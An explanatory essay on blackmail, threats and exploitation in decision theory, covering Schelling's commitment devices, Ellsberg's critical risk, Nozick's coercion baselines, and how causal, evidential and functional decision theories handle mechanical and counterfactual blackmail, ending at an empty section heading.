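# Blackmail and exploitation in decision theory: when agents should pay, refuse or exploit

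## What does a threat look like in decision theory?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Blackmail is one of its harder cases. One agent, the threatener, makes a demand and threatens harm if it isn't met, and the other, the target, must pay or refuse. In law, "blackmail" often means a threat to reveal a secret, but decision theorists use the word for any demand backed by a threat of harm, and many of them use "extortion" for the same thing. Exploitation is a broader notion. An agent is exploitable if someone who knows how it makes decisions can set up situations in which it predictably loses.

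The economist Thomas Schelling and the strategist Daniel Ellsberg worked out much of the logic of threats in the United States in the late 1950s, largely with nuclear deterrence in mind. Philosophers came to the subject separately, after Robert Nozick published a puzzle in 1969 about an agent whose choice someone else has already predicted. Both lines of work apply when the threatener is also a predictor, because whether a threat is made then depends on how the target would respond. An agent with a firm reputation for refusing may never receive the demands that an agent who always gives in attracts. Yet once a threat has arrived, paying often looks better than refusing, and the central dispute is whether refusing can be rational at that point.

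### Three moves

The simplest model of a threat is a game with three moves. The threatener first decides whether to make the threat. If it does, the target pays or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat or drops it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* uses the same order of moves, but the threatener also picks the size of the threat at the start.

Four letters cover the quantities that matter:

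- c is the payment that the threatener demands.
- D is the damage to the target if the threatener carries out the threat.
- k is what carrying out the threat costs the threatener.
- e is the error rate of a predictor, the chance that its forecast of an agent's choice is wrong. It plays no part until a predictor enters the game.

With the situation before any threat as zero, the outcomes are these.

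| What happens | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, target pays | −c | +c |
| Threat, target refuses, threatener carries it out | −D | −k |
| Threat, target refuses, threatener lets it drop | 0 | 0 |

The damage D must be larger than c, or the target would rather take the harm than pay. The cost k must be larger than zero, or the threatener would lose nothing by doing the harm anyway. *Extortion and trade negotiations* states similar conditions for a game tree of the same shape: surrender is the threatener's best outcome, it leaves the target worse off than if nothing had happened, and carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off than dropping it.

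The table gives outcomes in dollars, which are adequate for the arithmetic here. Strictly, the entries should be utilities, which measure how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another, because a thousand dollars matters more to a poor target than to a rich one.

### Why a costly threat should fail

Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction. They start at the last move, find what a rational player would do there, and use the answer to work out the move before it.

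At the third move, the target has already refused to pay. Carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off by k and gain it nothing, so a rational threatener drops the threat. The target can foresee this at the second move. It would lose c by paying and nothing by refusing, so it refuses. The threatener can foresee the refusal at the first move, so it has no reason to make the threat. If writing the letter takes any effort, the threatener strictly prefers not to write it.

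A threat is not credible if carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) shows in a formal model that such a threat cannot extract money from the victim when the threatener cannot bind itself to act. The paper also considers threateners who would gain by doing the harm. Their success depends on whether they can repeat the threat after being paid, because a target gains little by paying someone who can make the same demand again.

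Backward induction does, however, exclude an outcome that is stable in the standard game-theoretic sense. Suppose the threatener plans to threaten and to carry out the threat if refused, and the target plans to pay. This pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can do better by changing only its own plan. The target would lose D instead of c by refusing. The threatener would gain nothing by planning not to carry out the threat, because the target pays and the third move never comes. But the equilibrium depends on a third move that the threatener would not actually make if the target refused. Reinhard Selten's stricter notion of subgame perfect equilibrium, from 1965, excludes it by requiring each player's plan to be rational at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches.

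### How a threatener makes the threat believable

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, gave the classic account of how real threats work. He focused on threats that the threatener has no incentive to carry out, before the event or after it. The threatener does have an incentive to *bind himself* to carrying out the threat, because a threat that succeeds never has to be fulfilled. Schelling set aside the case in which someone announces that he will fight if attacked and would in fact want to, since that only tells the other side about his incentives. *Credible commitments* points out that a threat is a burden to its maker when it fails, whereas a promise is a burden when it succeeds.

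A commitment, in this sense, is a step that fixes a later choice so that the agent can no longer revise it. In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay no more than $16,000. Telling the seller this doesn't prove that he would refuse to pay more. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying more would now gain him at most $4,000 of surplus and cost him $5,000, so he really will walk away above $16,000, and he can prove it by showing the seller the contract.

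The same trick fixes the third move of the threat game. Suppose the threatener puts up a forfeit larger than k, which it loses if the target refuses and it doesn't do the harm. If k is $5,000 and the forfeit is $10,000, a threatener that meets a refusal loses $5,000 by carrying out the threat and $10,000 by dropping it, so it carries it out. The target can see this, and pays because c is less than D. By making one of its own options worse, the threatener gets c without losing the forfeit or spending the $5,000.

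Schelling pointed out that the seller can try to undo such a contract by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. The contract therefore moves the negotiation to the third party, and it binds the buyer only to the extent that this person is hard for the seller to reach.

Other devices take the decision out of the threatener's hands more completely:

- *Automatic mechanisms.* A person who carries explosives in such a way that any assault must set them off may deter attackers better than one who keeps control of the detonator. A driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop leaves the other driver to prevent the crash. Schelling borrowed a term from accident law for this, the "last clear chance": the committed party arranges for the other side to have it.
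- *Delegates.* The threatener can hand the business to an agent whose pay or reputation depends on carrying out the threat and who bears none of the further costs. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than the driver it insures, because it has a reputation to keep up for the next accident.
- *Reputation.* A threatener who will face many targets can point to what backing down would cost it with the others. It can even stake its reputation with the target itself, if the two will meet again.
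- *Apparent irrationality.* A man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it, Schelling observed, if his eyes are bloodshot. A threatener may pretend to be vengeful, or pretend to believe mistakenly that k is small. The pretence comes most easily to people who really are vengeful.

A threatener can also make a large threat more believable by dividing it into a series of small ones. A recipient will find it hard to believe that a donor would end all foreign aid over a minor misuse of funds, but much easier to believe that the donor would reduce aid slightly for each misuse. After the first few reductions, the recipient learns to expect the rest.

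Ellsberg arrived at much the same list in a 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, which RAND later reprinted (Ellsberg, 1968). The lecture starts from the problem that carrying out a threat usually harms the threatener or is irrational, and names four ways around it. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up something it will forfeit if it backs down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. Ellsberg added that some threateners, such as Hitler, really are irrational.

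### How likely does the threat have to be?

Backward induction gives a definite answer about whether the threatener will follow through, but targets can rarely be that sure. One of Ellsberg's examples was a robbery in New York in December 1958, which Casselman retells in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*. A grey-haired woman pushed a note through a bank teller's window. A glass of colourless liquid, which she claimed was acid, stood on the ledge. The note said that she had two men in the bank, that she would throw the acid in the teller's face and that somebody would get shot. The teller gave her $3,420. Outside, she dropped the bag on the sidewalk, and when somebody tried to hand it back, she ran away.

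Once the teller had refused, throwing the acid would have gained the robber nothing and brought her a much heavier sentence. By backward induction, he should therefore have refused. But the injury would have been so bad that he could have had good reason to comply even if he thought she probably would not throw it.

Let p be the target's probability that the threatener will carry out the threat if the target refuses. Paying costs c for certain. Refusing costs D with probability p and nothing otherwise, so the average loss from refusing is p × D. The target does better to pay when p × D is larger than c, which is to say when

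p > c/D.

Ellsberg called the threshold the critical risk. In Casselman's example, resistance that goes unpunished costs the victim 0, compliance costs 20 and resistance that meets with punishment costs 100, so the critical risk is 20/100, or one in five. (Casselman at one point ranks compliance as less damaging than successful resistance. That must be a slip, since his answer of 1/5 requires the opposite order.)

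When the threatener asks for little and threatens a great deal, the threshold is very low. With c = $1,000 and D = $1,000,000, it is 0.1 percent. A target who puts the chance of execution at 0.2 percent should pay, because refusing would lose $2,000 on average, while one who puts it at 0.05 percent should refuse, because the average loss is only $500. Refusing on these grounds requires more than 99.9 percent confidence that the threatener will back down, and few arguments about other people's rationality justify that much confidence. So the backward-induction result is valid but gives targets less protection than it seems to.

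The threatener's cost k is not in the formula. It matters only through p, because a threat with a higher k is less believable. A larger D lowers the threshold, but it can also lower p. Schelling remarked that a threat cannot be too large to deter unless its size makes it hard to believe. If everyone believed that small misdemeanours would be punished with atomic destruction, the threat would be excessive but would still deter.

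*The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) applies the same reasoning to a nuclear first strike. It defines the critical risk as the probability of an American attack at which the Soviet Union would be indifferent between striking and waiting. This probability is a ratio of the same form as in blackmail. It equals the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being the victim of a first strike, with both losses measured relative to peace. In both settings the inputs are one side's private estimates, and Ellsberg concluded his blackmail lecture by calling successful blackmail an art, beyond the scope of logic.

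### Expected utility, and two ways to compute it

Comparing c with p × D applies a general rule that most decision theorists accept, which is that a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probabilities. The agent asks how likely each outcome is on the supposition that it performs the act, and counts the act as a piece of evidence like any other:

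EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is the act, o ranges over the possible outcomes, U(o) is the utility of o, and P(o | a) is the probability of o given a.

Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would bring about:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

The expression do(a) means that the agent imagines intervening to perform the act a while everything the act cannot influence stays the same. Facts about the past therefore keep their earlier probabilities.

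The two formulas usually give the same number. Suppose a target holds a threatening letter, and the target's choice reveals nothing except what the threatener will do next. Both formulas then give −c for paying and −p × D for refusing. They give different numbers when an act is evidence about something it does not cause. Newcomb's problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb and published by Nozick, isolates this difference.

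An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it forecast that the agent would take both. The agent knows all this, and knows that the predictor errs 1 percent of the time (e = 0.01).

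An EDT agent reasons that if it takes only the opaque box, the predictor has probably foreseen this:

- Take one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Take both: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

It takes one box. A CDT agent reasons that the money is already in the box or not, and that nothing it does now can change that. Let m be its probability that the million is there. It uses the same m for both acts:

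- Take one box: m × $1,000,000.
- Take both: m × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

CDT takes both boxes because doing so is better by $1,000 whatever m is. Defenders of CDT add that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both, whatever she saw there. Defenders of one-boxing reply that agents who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars, while those who follow CDT nearly always leave with $1,000. Defenders of CDT usually answer that the predictor has set out to reward one-boxers, and that this doesn't make two-boxers' reasoning wrong. Philosophers have not settled the matter, and the same disagreement arises when the predictor makes threats, with losses in place of gains.

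### Predictors, policies and commitments

The predictor in Newcomb's problem needs a model of the agent, not magical powers. A model is some way of working out what the agent would do in a situation before the agent does it. The predictor might model a computer program by reading its code or running a copy, and a person or firm by looking at past behaviour or knowing the rule they follow. A robber who has heard that a bank tells its staff to hand over the money already has a usable model of the teller.

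The forecast does not have to be very accurate either. In Newcomb's problem, EDT recommends one box for any error rate e below 49.95 percent, so a forecast barely better than a coin toss is enough. A threatener needs a more accurate forecast. Suppose it demands c = $1,000, has committed to carrying out its threat whenever a target refuses, and spends k = $5,000 each time it does so. Half of all possible targets would pay. If it threatens people at random, it loses an average of $2,000 per threat, because it collects $1,000 half the time and spends $5,000 the other half. If it instead forecasts each person's choice with e = 10 percent and threatens only those it expects to pay, then out of 100 people it threatens 45 who pay and 5 who refuse. It collects $45,000 and spends $25,000, for a profit of $20,000. At e = 20 percent, it threatens 40 who pay and 10 who refuse, and loses $10,000. It breaks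 even at an error rate of one in six.

The predictor models the target's policy, a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. "Never pay" and "pay whenever the chance of execution exceeds c/D" are both policies. An agent has a policy even if it has never thought about one, since there is some fact about what it would do on receiving a given letter. An agent can arrive at refusal by judging whole policies instead of single acts. It can also do so by following functional decision theory (FDT), under which it chooses the best output of its decision procedure wherever someone computes or predicts that output.

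A firm with a policy of never paying ransom has made a commitment only if it has made itself unable to pay. Otherwise, it may follow the policy for years and drop it on the day someone takes its director hostage. Schelling listed several ways for potential targets to make themselves unable to give in. A time lock on a bank vault prevents staff from opening it under duress. Universities protect instructors from pressure to change grades by forbidding changes once a grade is on record. He also raised the perhaps impractical idea of a law that would immediately confine a kidnap victim's friends and relatives, so that the kidnapper would have no one to negotiate with.

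All of these defences work by influencing the threatener before it acts. Schelling warned that obstinacy, disbelief and being out of town do no good once the threatener has bound itself, for example by setting up a machine that does the harm unless payment arrives (the simplest form of mechanical blackmail). If the target in the running example has made itself unable to pay $1,000 and the threatener has made itself unable to relent, the target loses $1,000,000 and the threatener loses $5,000.

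## How does a threat differ from an offer?

An agent that refused every conditional demand would give threateners little to gain, but it could never buy anything, because sellers make conditional demands too. A café that won't serve a hamburger until the customer pays $5 is proposing to treat her worse if she refuses than if she pays. An agent that wants to ignore threats but still accept trades has to tell them apart, and it can't rely on the wording. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out, from a pharmaceutical company.

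A threat and an offer can present an agent with the same two outcomes, so the agent can't tell them apart by comparing those outcomes alone. Suppose a robber demands $1,000 and will otherwise do $1,000,000 of damage, while a company charges $1,000 for a drug that prevents an illness from doing the same amount of damage. The robber's victim and the patient each lose $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing. But without the proposal, the victim would have lost nothing, while the patient would still have lost $1,000,000.

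Philosophers use "proposal" for threats and offers alike. The words "proposer" and "recipient" likewise leave open which of the two a case involves.

### Nozick's baseline

Nozick's "Coercion" (1969) set the terms for most later work on threats. On his account, one person coerces another by credibly announcing a consequence that makes some act less attractive, in order to stop the other from doing it. The coercion succeeds if the other person refrains at least partly to avoid that consequence. The announcement is a threat if the consequence would leave the recipient worse off than the baseline, which is the "normal or natural or expected course of events".

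The test compares the baseline with the branch of the proposal that the recipient likes less. For the robber's victim, the less-liked branch is keeping her money and getting hurt. People who keep their money normally aren't hurt, so the robber is making a threat. For a travel agent's customer, the less-liked branch is paying nothing and getting no holiday. That is what normally happens, so the travel agent is making an offer.

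Stevens (1988), in *Coercive Offers*, developed a finer version that compares the value of each of the recipient's acts with its value if no proposal had been made. A threat lowers the value of one act, an offer raises the value of one act, and both leave the value of the other act unchanged. The robber's victim loses $1,000 by giving it away with or without a robbery, but the threat lowers the value of keeping it from zero to −$1,000,000. For the patient, the offer raises the value of paying from −$1,001,000 to −$1,000 and leaves the value of not paying unchanged. This version also handles proposals that nobody would accept, so a handful of beans for a cow is still an offer and "your money or I'll scold you" is still a threat.

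### Expected or morally required?

"Normal" and "expected" can describe what usually happens or what ought to happen. The two usually coincide, but Nozick gave a case in which they don't. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, for reasons unconnected with the slave's behaviour. One day he proposes to skip the next day's beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, because refusing leaves the slave no worse off than on any other day, but it is a threat compared with what morality requires, because nobody should be beating him.

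According to Kiener's *Coercion*, Nozick's answer was to use "the course of events that the recipient of the action prefers". The slave prefers the morally required course, so he faces a threat. In another of Nozick's cases, a drug dealer who normally charges an addict $20 says that today he will supply the drug only if the addict beats somebody up. Morality presumably requires the dealer to supply nothing, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement. According to *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?*, Nozick counted this proposal as a threat too, judged by the expected baseline. Since a recipient always prefers the better of the two courses, a proposal is in effect a threat under this rule whenever refusal would leave the recipient below at least one of the baselines.

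Michael Gorr objected that if the recipient's preferences matter when the baselines diverge, it is unclear why they should matter less when the baselines coincide. But if preferences always set the baseline, a power company that cuts off customers who don't pay is threatening them, because people would generally prefer free electricity. An employer who dismisses workers for shirking is threatening them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats this as a reason to reject Gorr's proposal, and it is a strong reason for any agent that refuses threats but wants to trade.

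Other philosophers use the moral baseline throughout. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is the standard defence, held that a proposal is a threat if refusal would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which often means that the proposer would violate her rights. This test classifies the slave's case correctly but has trouble with ordinary blackmail. *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve* (2012) gives the example of someone who demands money from a celebrity for keeping quiet about an illegitimate child. Publishing or selling the story would be lawful, yet most people consider the demand a clear case of blackmail. Stevens goes further and considers a blackmailer who threatens to tell the police about an attempt to pervert the course of justice. Telling them is a citizen's duty, yet the blackmailer is still making a threat. Some defenders of moral baselines therefore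 add that a permissible act can become an illegitimate threat if the proposer ties it improperly to a demand, but then the classification depends mostly on what counts as improper.

The same gap appears in contracts. *semi open thread blackmail* describes one agent agreeing to make a car for another for £100, under a contract that leaves out the colour. The buyer much prefers black. Black paint costs the maker £1 and green paint costs £150, so the buyer assumes that the car will be black. If the maker then asked for another £50 not to paint it green, the buyer would reasonably feel threatened, even though the contract does not forbid green paint.

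Zimmerman argues in *Coercive Wage Offers* that if coercion depends on a moral baseline, people who disagree about whether capitalist employers coerce their workers must first settle what those workers are owed, and the charge of coercion adds nothing to that argument. Kiener reports a related objection that a moral baseline makes the case against wage labour circular. Critics want to say that wage labour is wrong because it is coercive, but they can't if it counts as coercive only because it is wrong.

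The expected baseline avoids these problems, but a proposer can manipulate it. The slave owner made beatings normal by beating the slave. Zimmerman described an employer on an island who offers a destitute person a job that pays barely enough to live on, and who stops anyone from building a boat. The job is better than destitution. Zimmerman proposed asking how the recipient would have fared without the employer's special interference, and by that standard he judged the offer coercive.

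Harry Frankfurt preferred to ask what would happen if the proposer didn't intervene. By this test, a dealer who raises his price is making a poorer offer. That seems right to Stevens, whose own test treats a monopolist's price rise as partly a threat. But Stevens also showed that Frankfurt's test goes wrong when the sanction is itself a failure to act. It classes a parent who says "no pocket money if you misbehave" as making an offer, because a parent who does nothing keeps the money. Frankfurt added conditions to deal with such cases, but Stevens found counterexamples to those as well.

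### Do the payoffs contain a default?

All these tests assume that there is a fact about what would have happened by default, and that this fact matters to the recipient's choice. An agent that has just received a demand might ask why it should care, since it can no longer choose the course of events without the demand. It can only pay or refuse, and the payoffs of those two acts are the same for the robber's victim and the patient. If the agent compares the robber's demand with the worst he could have done, his leaving its car intact looks like a gift, and if it compares the café's $5 charge with an imaginary world in which the hamburgers are free, the charge looks like a harm.

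On this view, "blackmail" may be a label that people attach to a proposal after some mental process they don't understand has inclined them not to cooperate, rather than the name of a property of decision problems. The rule "don't respond to blackmail" would then leave the hard part, identifying blackmail, to intuition. People could follow the rule well enough because they already have the intuition, but a theory of rational choice could not include the rule until someone worked out what the intuition detects.

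The objection is right about the choice between paying and refusing, considered alone. It is weaker against the whole game, because the payoffs of a threat and a trade differ once we include what happens when no proposal is made. In the threat game, a target that receives no threat gets zero, and one that is threatened gets zero or less however it responds. In a trade, a buyer who receives no offer also gets zero, but an offer lets the buyer do better.

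That helps only if there is a single alternative. A proposer usually has many, and the theorist has to choose one to be the "no proposal" branch. Choosing the one that takes the proposer the least effort works for bombing a car and making a hamburger, since both take work and leaving people alone does not. It fails for the slave owner if beating has become a habit, and for a factory that would have to spend money to stop polluting a river.

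### Costly steps aimed at the recipient

Another approach looks at what the proposer stands to lose. Carrying out a threat leaves the threatener worse off by k, so planning to do so makes sense only as a way to obtain payment. This suggests defining blackmail by three conditions: the proposer takes a step that is in itself bad for it, the step makes sense only because it pushes the recipient into an act that benefits the proposer, and the recipient would prefer the proposer to be unable to take such steps.

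The definition fits a man who arranges for a servant to publish love letters that would embarrass both him and his lover, unless she gives him a vase. But it also fits much of ordinary commerce. Suppose a collector owns one of a pair of antique shoes, and a dealer finds the other and buys it before she can, to sell it to her at a higher price. He has spent money on something he doesn't want, the purchase makes sense only if she pays him, and she would prefer that he couldn't do it. If the shoe cost him $19.98 and he binds himself to accept nothing below $20, that commitment also meets all three conditions, though shops with fixed prices do the same every day.

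The definition also leaves out some threats. Someone who enjoys blowing up cars might demand $10,000 to leave one alone. The car's owner would probably see this as a threat rather than an offer. But carrying it out would cost the bomber nothing, so he meets none of the definition's conditions about costly steps.

### What happens to agents that others expect to refuse

A fourth test uses proposers' expectations instead of a natural default. Proposals of a certain kind are extortion if the recipient does better on average when proposers expect it to refuse them, and trade if it does better on average when proposers expect it to accept them.

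In the threat game, the threatener makes no threat if it expects the target to refuse, so the target gets 0. If it expects the target to pay, the target gets −$1,000, so the demand is extortion. If a patient is sure to refuse every drug company, nobody brings her the drug, so R is −$1,000,000 and A is −$1,000, and the sale is trade. The test also gives a sensible answer for the car contract. A maker who expected the buyer to refuse any surcharge would use the £1 paint, so the demand for £50 is extortion even though the contract permits green.

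People make threats only because they expect them to work, whereas rain falls whether or not people carry umbrellas. The Stanford Encyclopedia draws the same contrast in discussing when the law should excuse people who do wrong under threat. Legal rules don't affect the weather, but a lenient rule makes giving in to a threat more reasonable, and a strict one can make coercion less worthwhile for the coercer.

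An offer can be extortion under the counterfactual test even if nobody intends extortion. Suppose photographers wander around a city, taking pictures of couples and offering to sell them the pictures. None of them is looking for adulterers, but those who happen to work near discreet hotels make a living, while the others go out of business. If couples never paid, the photographers near the hotels would go out of business too. Their offers are therefore extortion under the counterfactual test, though they wouldn't be under a test based only on the photographers' motives.

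The dealer in antique shoes could be making a threat or an offer, depending on whether the collector would have found the second shoe without him. If she would have, she gains by refusing to deal with middlemen, because he would then have no reason to get to it first. If she would never have found it, she gains from his expecting her to pay.

The case of a drowning child shows more clearly how the distinction depends on the proposer's character. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on Nozick's article, explains that the verdict in his own example of a drowning man depends on whether rescue is normal. Suppose a passer-by will pull a child out of a pond only if the child's father pays $1,000. If the passer-by would have saved the child anyway once he saw that no money was coming, the father gains by being the sort of person who refuses, and the demand is extortion. If the passer-by would have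 walked on, the demand is trade, however badly he is behaving.

The father can't usually tell which kind of passer-by he has met, so consider a mixture. Suppose that everyone who expects payment demands the $1,000, and that a share q of passers-by would save the child for nothing if they expected none. A father who always pays loses c. One who always refuses loses D with probability 1 − q. Refusal is the better policy only when

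1 − q < c/D,

which has the same ratio on the right as Ellsberg's critical risk. If D is $1,000,000, an absurdly low figure for a child's life, refusal is better only if fewer than one passer-by in a thousand would walk away. The usual moral judgement, that the demand is outrageous, may be correct and still gives the father no reason to refuse it.

In a firefighters' strike, the city and the union each accuse the other of endangering the public. Suppose the firefighters' work is worth $100 million a year to the city, they could earn $60 million elsewhere, and they now receive $70 million and demand $85 million. If the city never gives in to strikes and has convinced the union of this, it keeps paying $70 million. If the union has convinced the city that it will never work for less than $85 million, it gets $85 million. Each side gains if the other expects it to hold out, so both positions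 count as extortion under the test. If both hold out, there is a strike and both lose. Employment at some wage between $60 million and $100 million still counts as trade, because a union that refused every wage would lose the jobs. The test can show that a bargain would benefit both sides, but not how to divide the gains. John Nash's theory of bargaining derives that division from what each side would get if talks failed.

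The hardest case is an agent that changes its own preferences. A threatener that dislikes doing harm can make itself enjoy it, and then say truthfully that it was going to burn down the recipient's house anyway but will refrain for $1,000. By the expected baseline this is an offer. The definition based on steps that are bad for the threatener no longer covers it either, because the agent now enjoys the harm. Under the counterfactual test, the proposal is extortion if the agent acquired the taste only because it expected people to pay, since a policy of refusal would have prevented the change. If it had the taste all along, it will burn down the houses of those who refuse, so they would do better to pay.

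Someone who meets such an agent may be unable to tell which history it has. With c at $1,000 and D at $1,000,000, a recipient who meets one genuine lover of arson loses $1,000,000 by refusing. Paying costs $1,000, plus $1,000 for every imitator the policy attracts, so it is cheaper as long as there are fewer than 999 imitators. The same question applies to the slave owner. If the owner beats the slave for reasons of his own, the slave gains by taking the deal, and refusing only gets him the usual beating. If the owner began the beatings to have something to sell, a policy of refusing might have prevented them. The owner is in the wrong by the moral baseline in either case. That baseline is appropriate for deciding whether the slave is to blame for what he does under pressure, which is the kind of question philosophers of coercion mostly care about, but it can't be used to work out which policy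 would leave the slave better off.

### Is the test circular?

Of the four approaches, the baseline test works in a modified form. A threat does leave the recipient worse off than some alternative, but an agent deciding whether to refuse should compare it with what the proposer would have done if the proposer had expected refusal. The counterfactual test uses that alternative, so it requires no judgment about what is normal or right.

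But the test defines extortion as the kind of proposal that an agent benefits from having a reputation for refusing. The advice "refuse extortion" then means "refuse what you benefit from having a reputation for refusing", so it is circular to classify a proposal as extortion and then cite that classification as a reason to refuse. Comparing R and A is not circular, because both depend on how proposers react to what they expect, and an agent can estimate them without using the word "extortion". Once the agent has those estimates, calling the proposal extortion adds no information.

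Causal decision theorists can accept all these classifications and still pay, because the letter has already arrived. The test gives them no reason to judge whole policies instead of single acts.

The test also requires us to specify which proposals count as the same kind, as the firefighter example showed, and how proposers would react if their expectations changed. Their reaction may depend on their prediction of the recipient, whose policy depends on its prediction of them. In that case, the test gives no answer until we specify who adapts to whom. Suppose a threatener demands $1,000 from everyone it meets, whatever it expects them to do, and always carries out its threat. People it expects to refuse lose $1,000,000, and people it expects to pay lose $1,000. A is higher than R, so the test classifies this threatener's demands as trade.

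## Why do causal and evidential agents pay, and can they commit not to?

A reputation for refusing doesn't deter a threatener who makes the same demand of everyone. Most threateners are more selective, because a failed threat leaves them worse off. The threatener in mechanical blackmail is as selective as possible, because she forecasts the target's choice perfectly and makes the threat only if the target would pay. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use the case to argue that CDT and EDT agents both invite blackmail.

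### A program that nobody can call off

The threatener has information that incriminates both her and the target. She has written a program that would publish it on the internet, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them. Once the program is running, she can't stop it, and it stops only if the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She would like the money but doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the target will pay. Her predictions are always right. The program sends the target a blackmail letter when it starts, and the target has just received one.

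In the notation of the threat game, c is $1,000, and D and k are both $1,000,000. Unlike that game, this case has no third move, because the threatener made her last choice when she started the program. The probability p that harm follows a refusal is therefore 1, far above the critical risk of one in a thousand.

Yudkowsky and Soares adapted the case from counterfactual blackmail, a problem Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. A researcher gets hold of the source code of an AI system that has grown rich on the stock market, so he can predict its behaviour perfectly. He has also built a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the AI at least $150 million each. Once deployed, the virus activates after a day unless the AI pays him $100 million first. He is very risk-averse and deploys it only if he is quite sure of being paid. The critical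 risk is now two-thirds, so the demand is large relative to the damage, but the AI still loses less by paying.

How sure does such a threatener need to be? If q is the probability that the target will pay, starting the program gains her c with probability q and loses her k with probability 1 − q. It is worth doing only if

q > k/(c + k).

For the researcher, this would be 60 percent if he cared only about his average winnings, and his aversion to risk raises it. For mechanical blackmail, it is just over 99.9 percent, so the blackmailer can target only agents that are practically certain to pay. An agent that follows a known theory to the letter is a good candidate if the theory tells it to pay.

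### The two calculations

A CDT agent with the letter in its hands compares two acts:

- Pay: −$1,000.
- Refuse: −$1,000,000.

CDT holds the prediction and the start of the program fixed because both are in the past, so the agent pays. It may know that it received the letter only because it is the kind of agent that pays, but its present choice can't change that.

EDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem but still pays in mechanical blackmail. It takes one box because its choice is evidence about a prediction that it hasn't seen, whereas the blackmail letter has already revealed the prediction. EDT takes account of everything the agent has observed, so once the agent knows that the program is running, its choice is no longer evidence about whether the blackmailer started it. Yudkowsky and Soares find the same pattern in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where an EDT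 agent that can see the million takes both. The agent would pay to wear a blindfold if it could arrange this beforehand.

An EDT agent cannot evaluate refusal when the predictor is perfect. It would need the probability of each outcome given that the letter has arrived and that it refuses, which is defined as a fraction with P(letter and refuse) as the denominator. A perfect predictor sends letters only to targets that will pay, so the denominator is zero and the fraction is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for EDT excludes any act with probability zero, so paying is the only act left and the agent pays without weighing refusal.

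A small error rate removes the difficulty. Suppose that the threatener's forecast is wrong with probability e, whichever way the target would choose. Let r be the agent's own prior probability that it would refuse on receiving the letter. Then

P(letter and refuse) = r × e

P(letter and pay) = (1 − r) × (1 − e).

If r is 10 percent and e is 0.01 percent, the first of these is one in 100,000. In that rare case, the program is running and nobody has stopped it, so the agent loses $1,000,000 for certain. If it pays instead, it loses $1,000. Neither r nor e affects these two figures, because the agent already knows that the letter has come. An EDT agent therefore pays whether the threatener errs once in a million forecasts or once in three.

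The exception is an EDT agent that was certain from the start that it would refuse. Its r is 1, so paying is now the act with probability zero, and the agent refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a defect in EDT because someone could get an EDT agent to do anything by giving it the right prior beliefs about itself. An agent following their own theory, FDT, refuses after receiving the letter without needing such a prior.

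### What a commitment is worth

Causal and evidential decision theory both change their advice if the target can commit itself before the threatener predicts its response. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* illustrates this with a milder case, in which a near-perfect predictor demands $100 to keep an embarrassing secret. The paper treats it as agreed that the target should commit to refusing if it can.

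The value of the commitment depends on the error rate. An uncommitted target pays whenever it receives a threat, which happens with probability 1 − e, so it loses (1 − e) × c on average. A committed target receives a threat only by mistake, but then suffers the full damage, so it loses e × D on average. The commitment is worth the difference:

(1 − e) × c − e × D.

| Error rate | Mechanical blackmail | Counterfactual blackmail |
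|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $100 million |
| 0.05 percent | $499.50 | $99.9 million |
| 10 percent | −$99,100 | $75 million |
| Value falls to zero at | about 0.1 percent | 40 percent |

These figures are the most that a target should pay for the commitment if the target is sure to attract the threatener's attention. If it sees only a one-in-ten chance of that, it should pay at most a tenth as much. CDT and EDT agree on these figures because a commitment made before the forecast both causes the threatener to predict a refusal and is evidence that she will predict one.

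Mechanical blackmail leaves very little room for error because the damage is a thousand times the payment. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a threatener who recognises every payer but mistakes 0.09 percent of refusers for payers. Someone who refuses then loses $900 on average and someone who pays loses $1,000, so a commitment would be worth $100. (They go on to say that paying is better at an error rate of 0.011 percent. That must be a slip for 0.11 percent, since a refuser would lose only $110 on average at the lower rate and $1,100 at the higher one.)

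Some philosophers think the standard theories aren't to blame if agents can commit in advance. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that a decision rule isn't at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), Meacham argues that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that we should reject it. Yudkowsky and Soares make the more practical objection that committing takes foresight and often money. An agent has to see the threat coming and find a way to bind itself, and do so again for each new kind of threat.

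### Contracts and delegates

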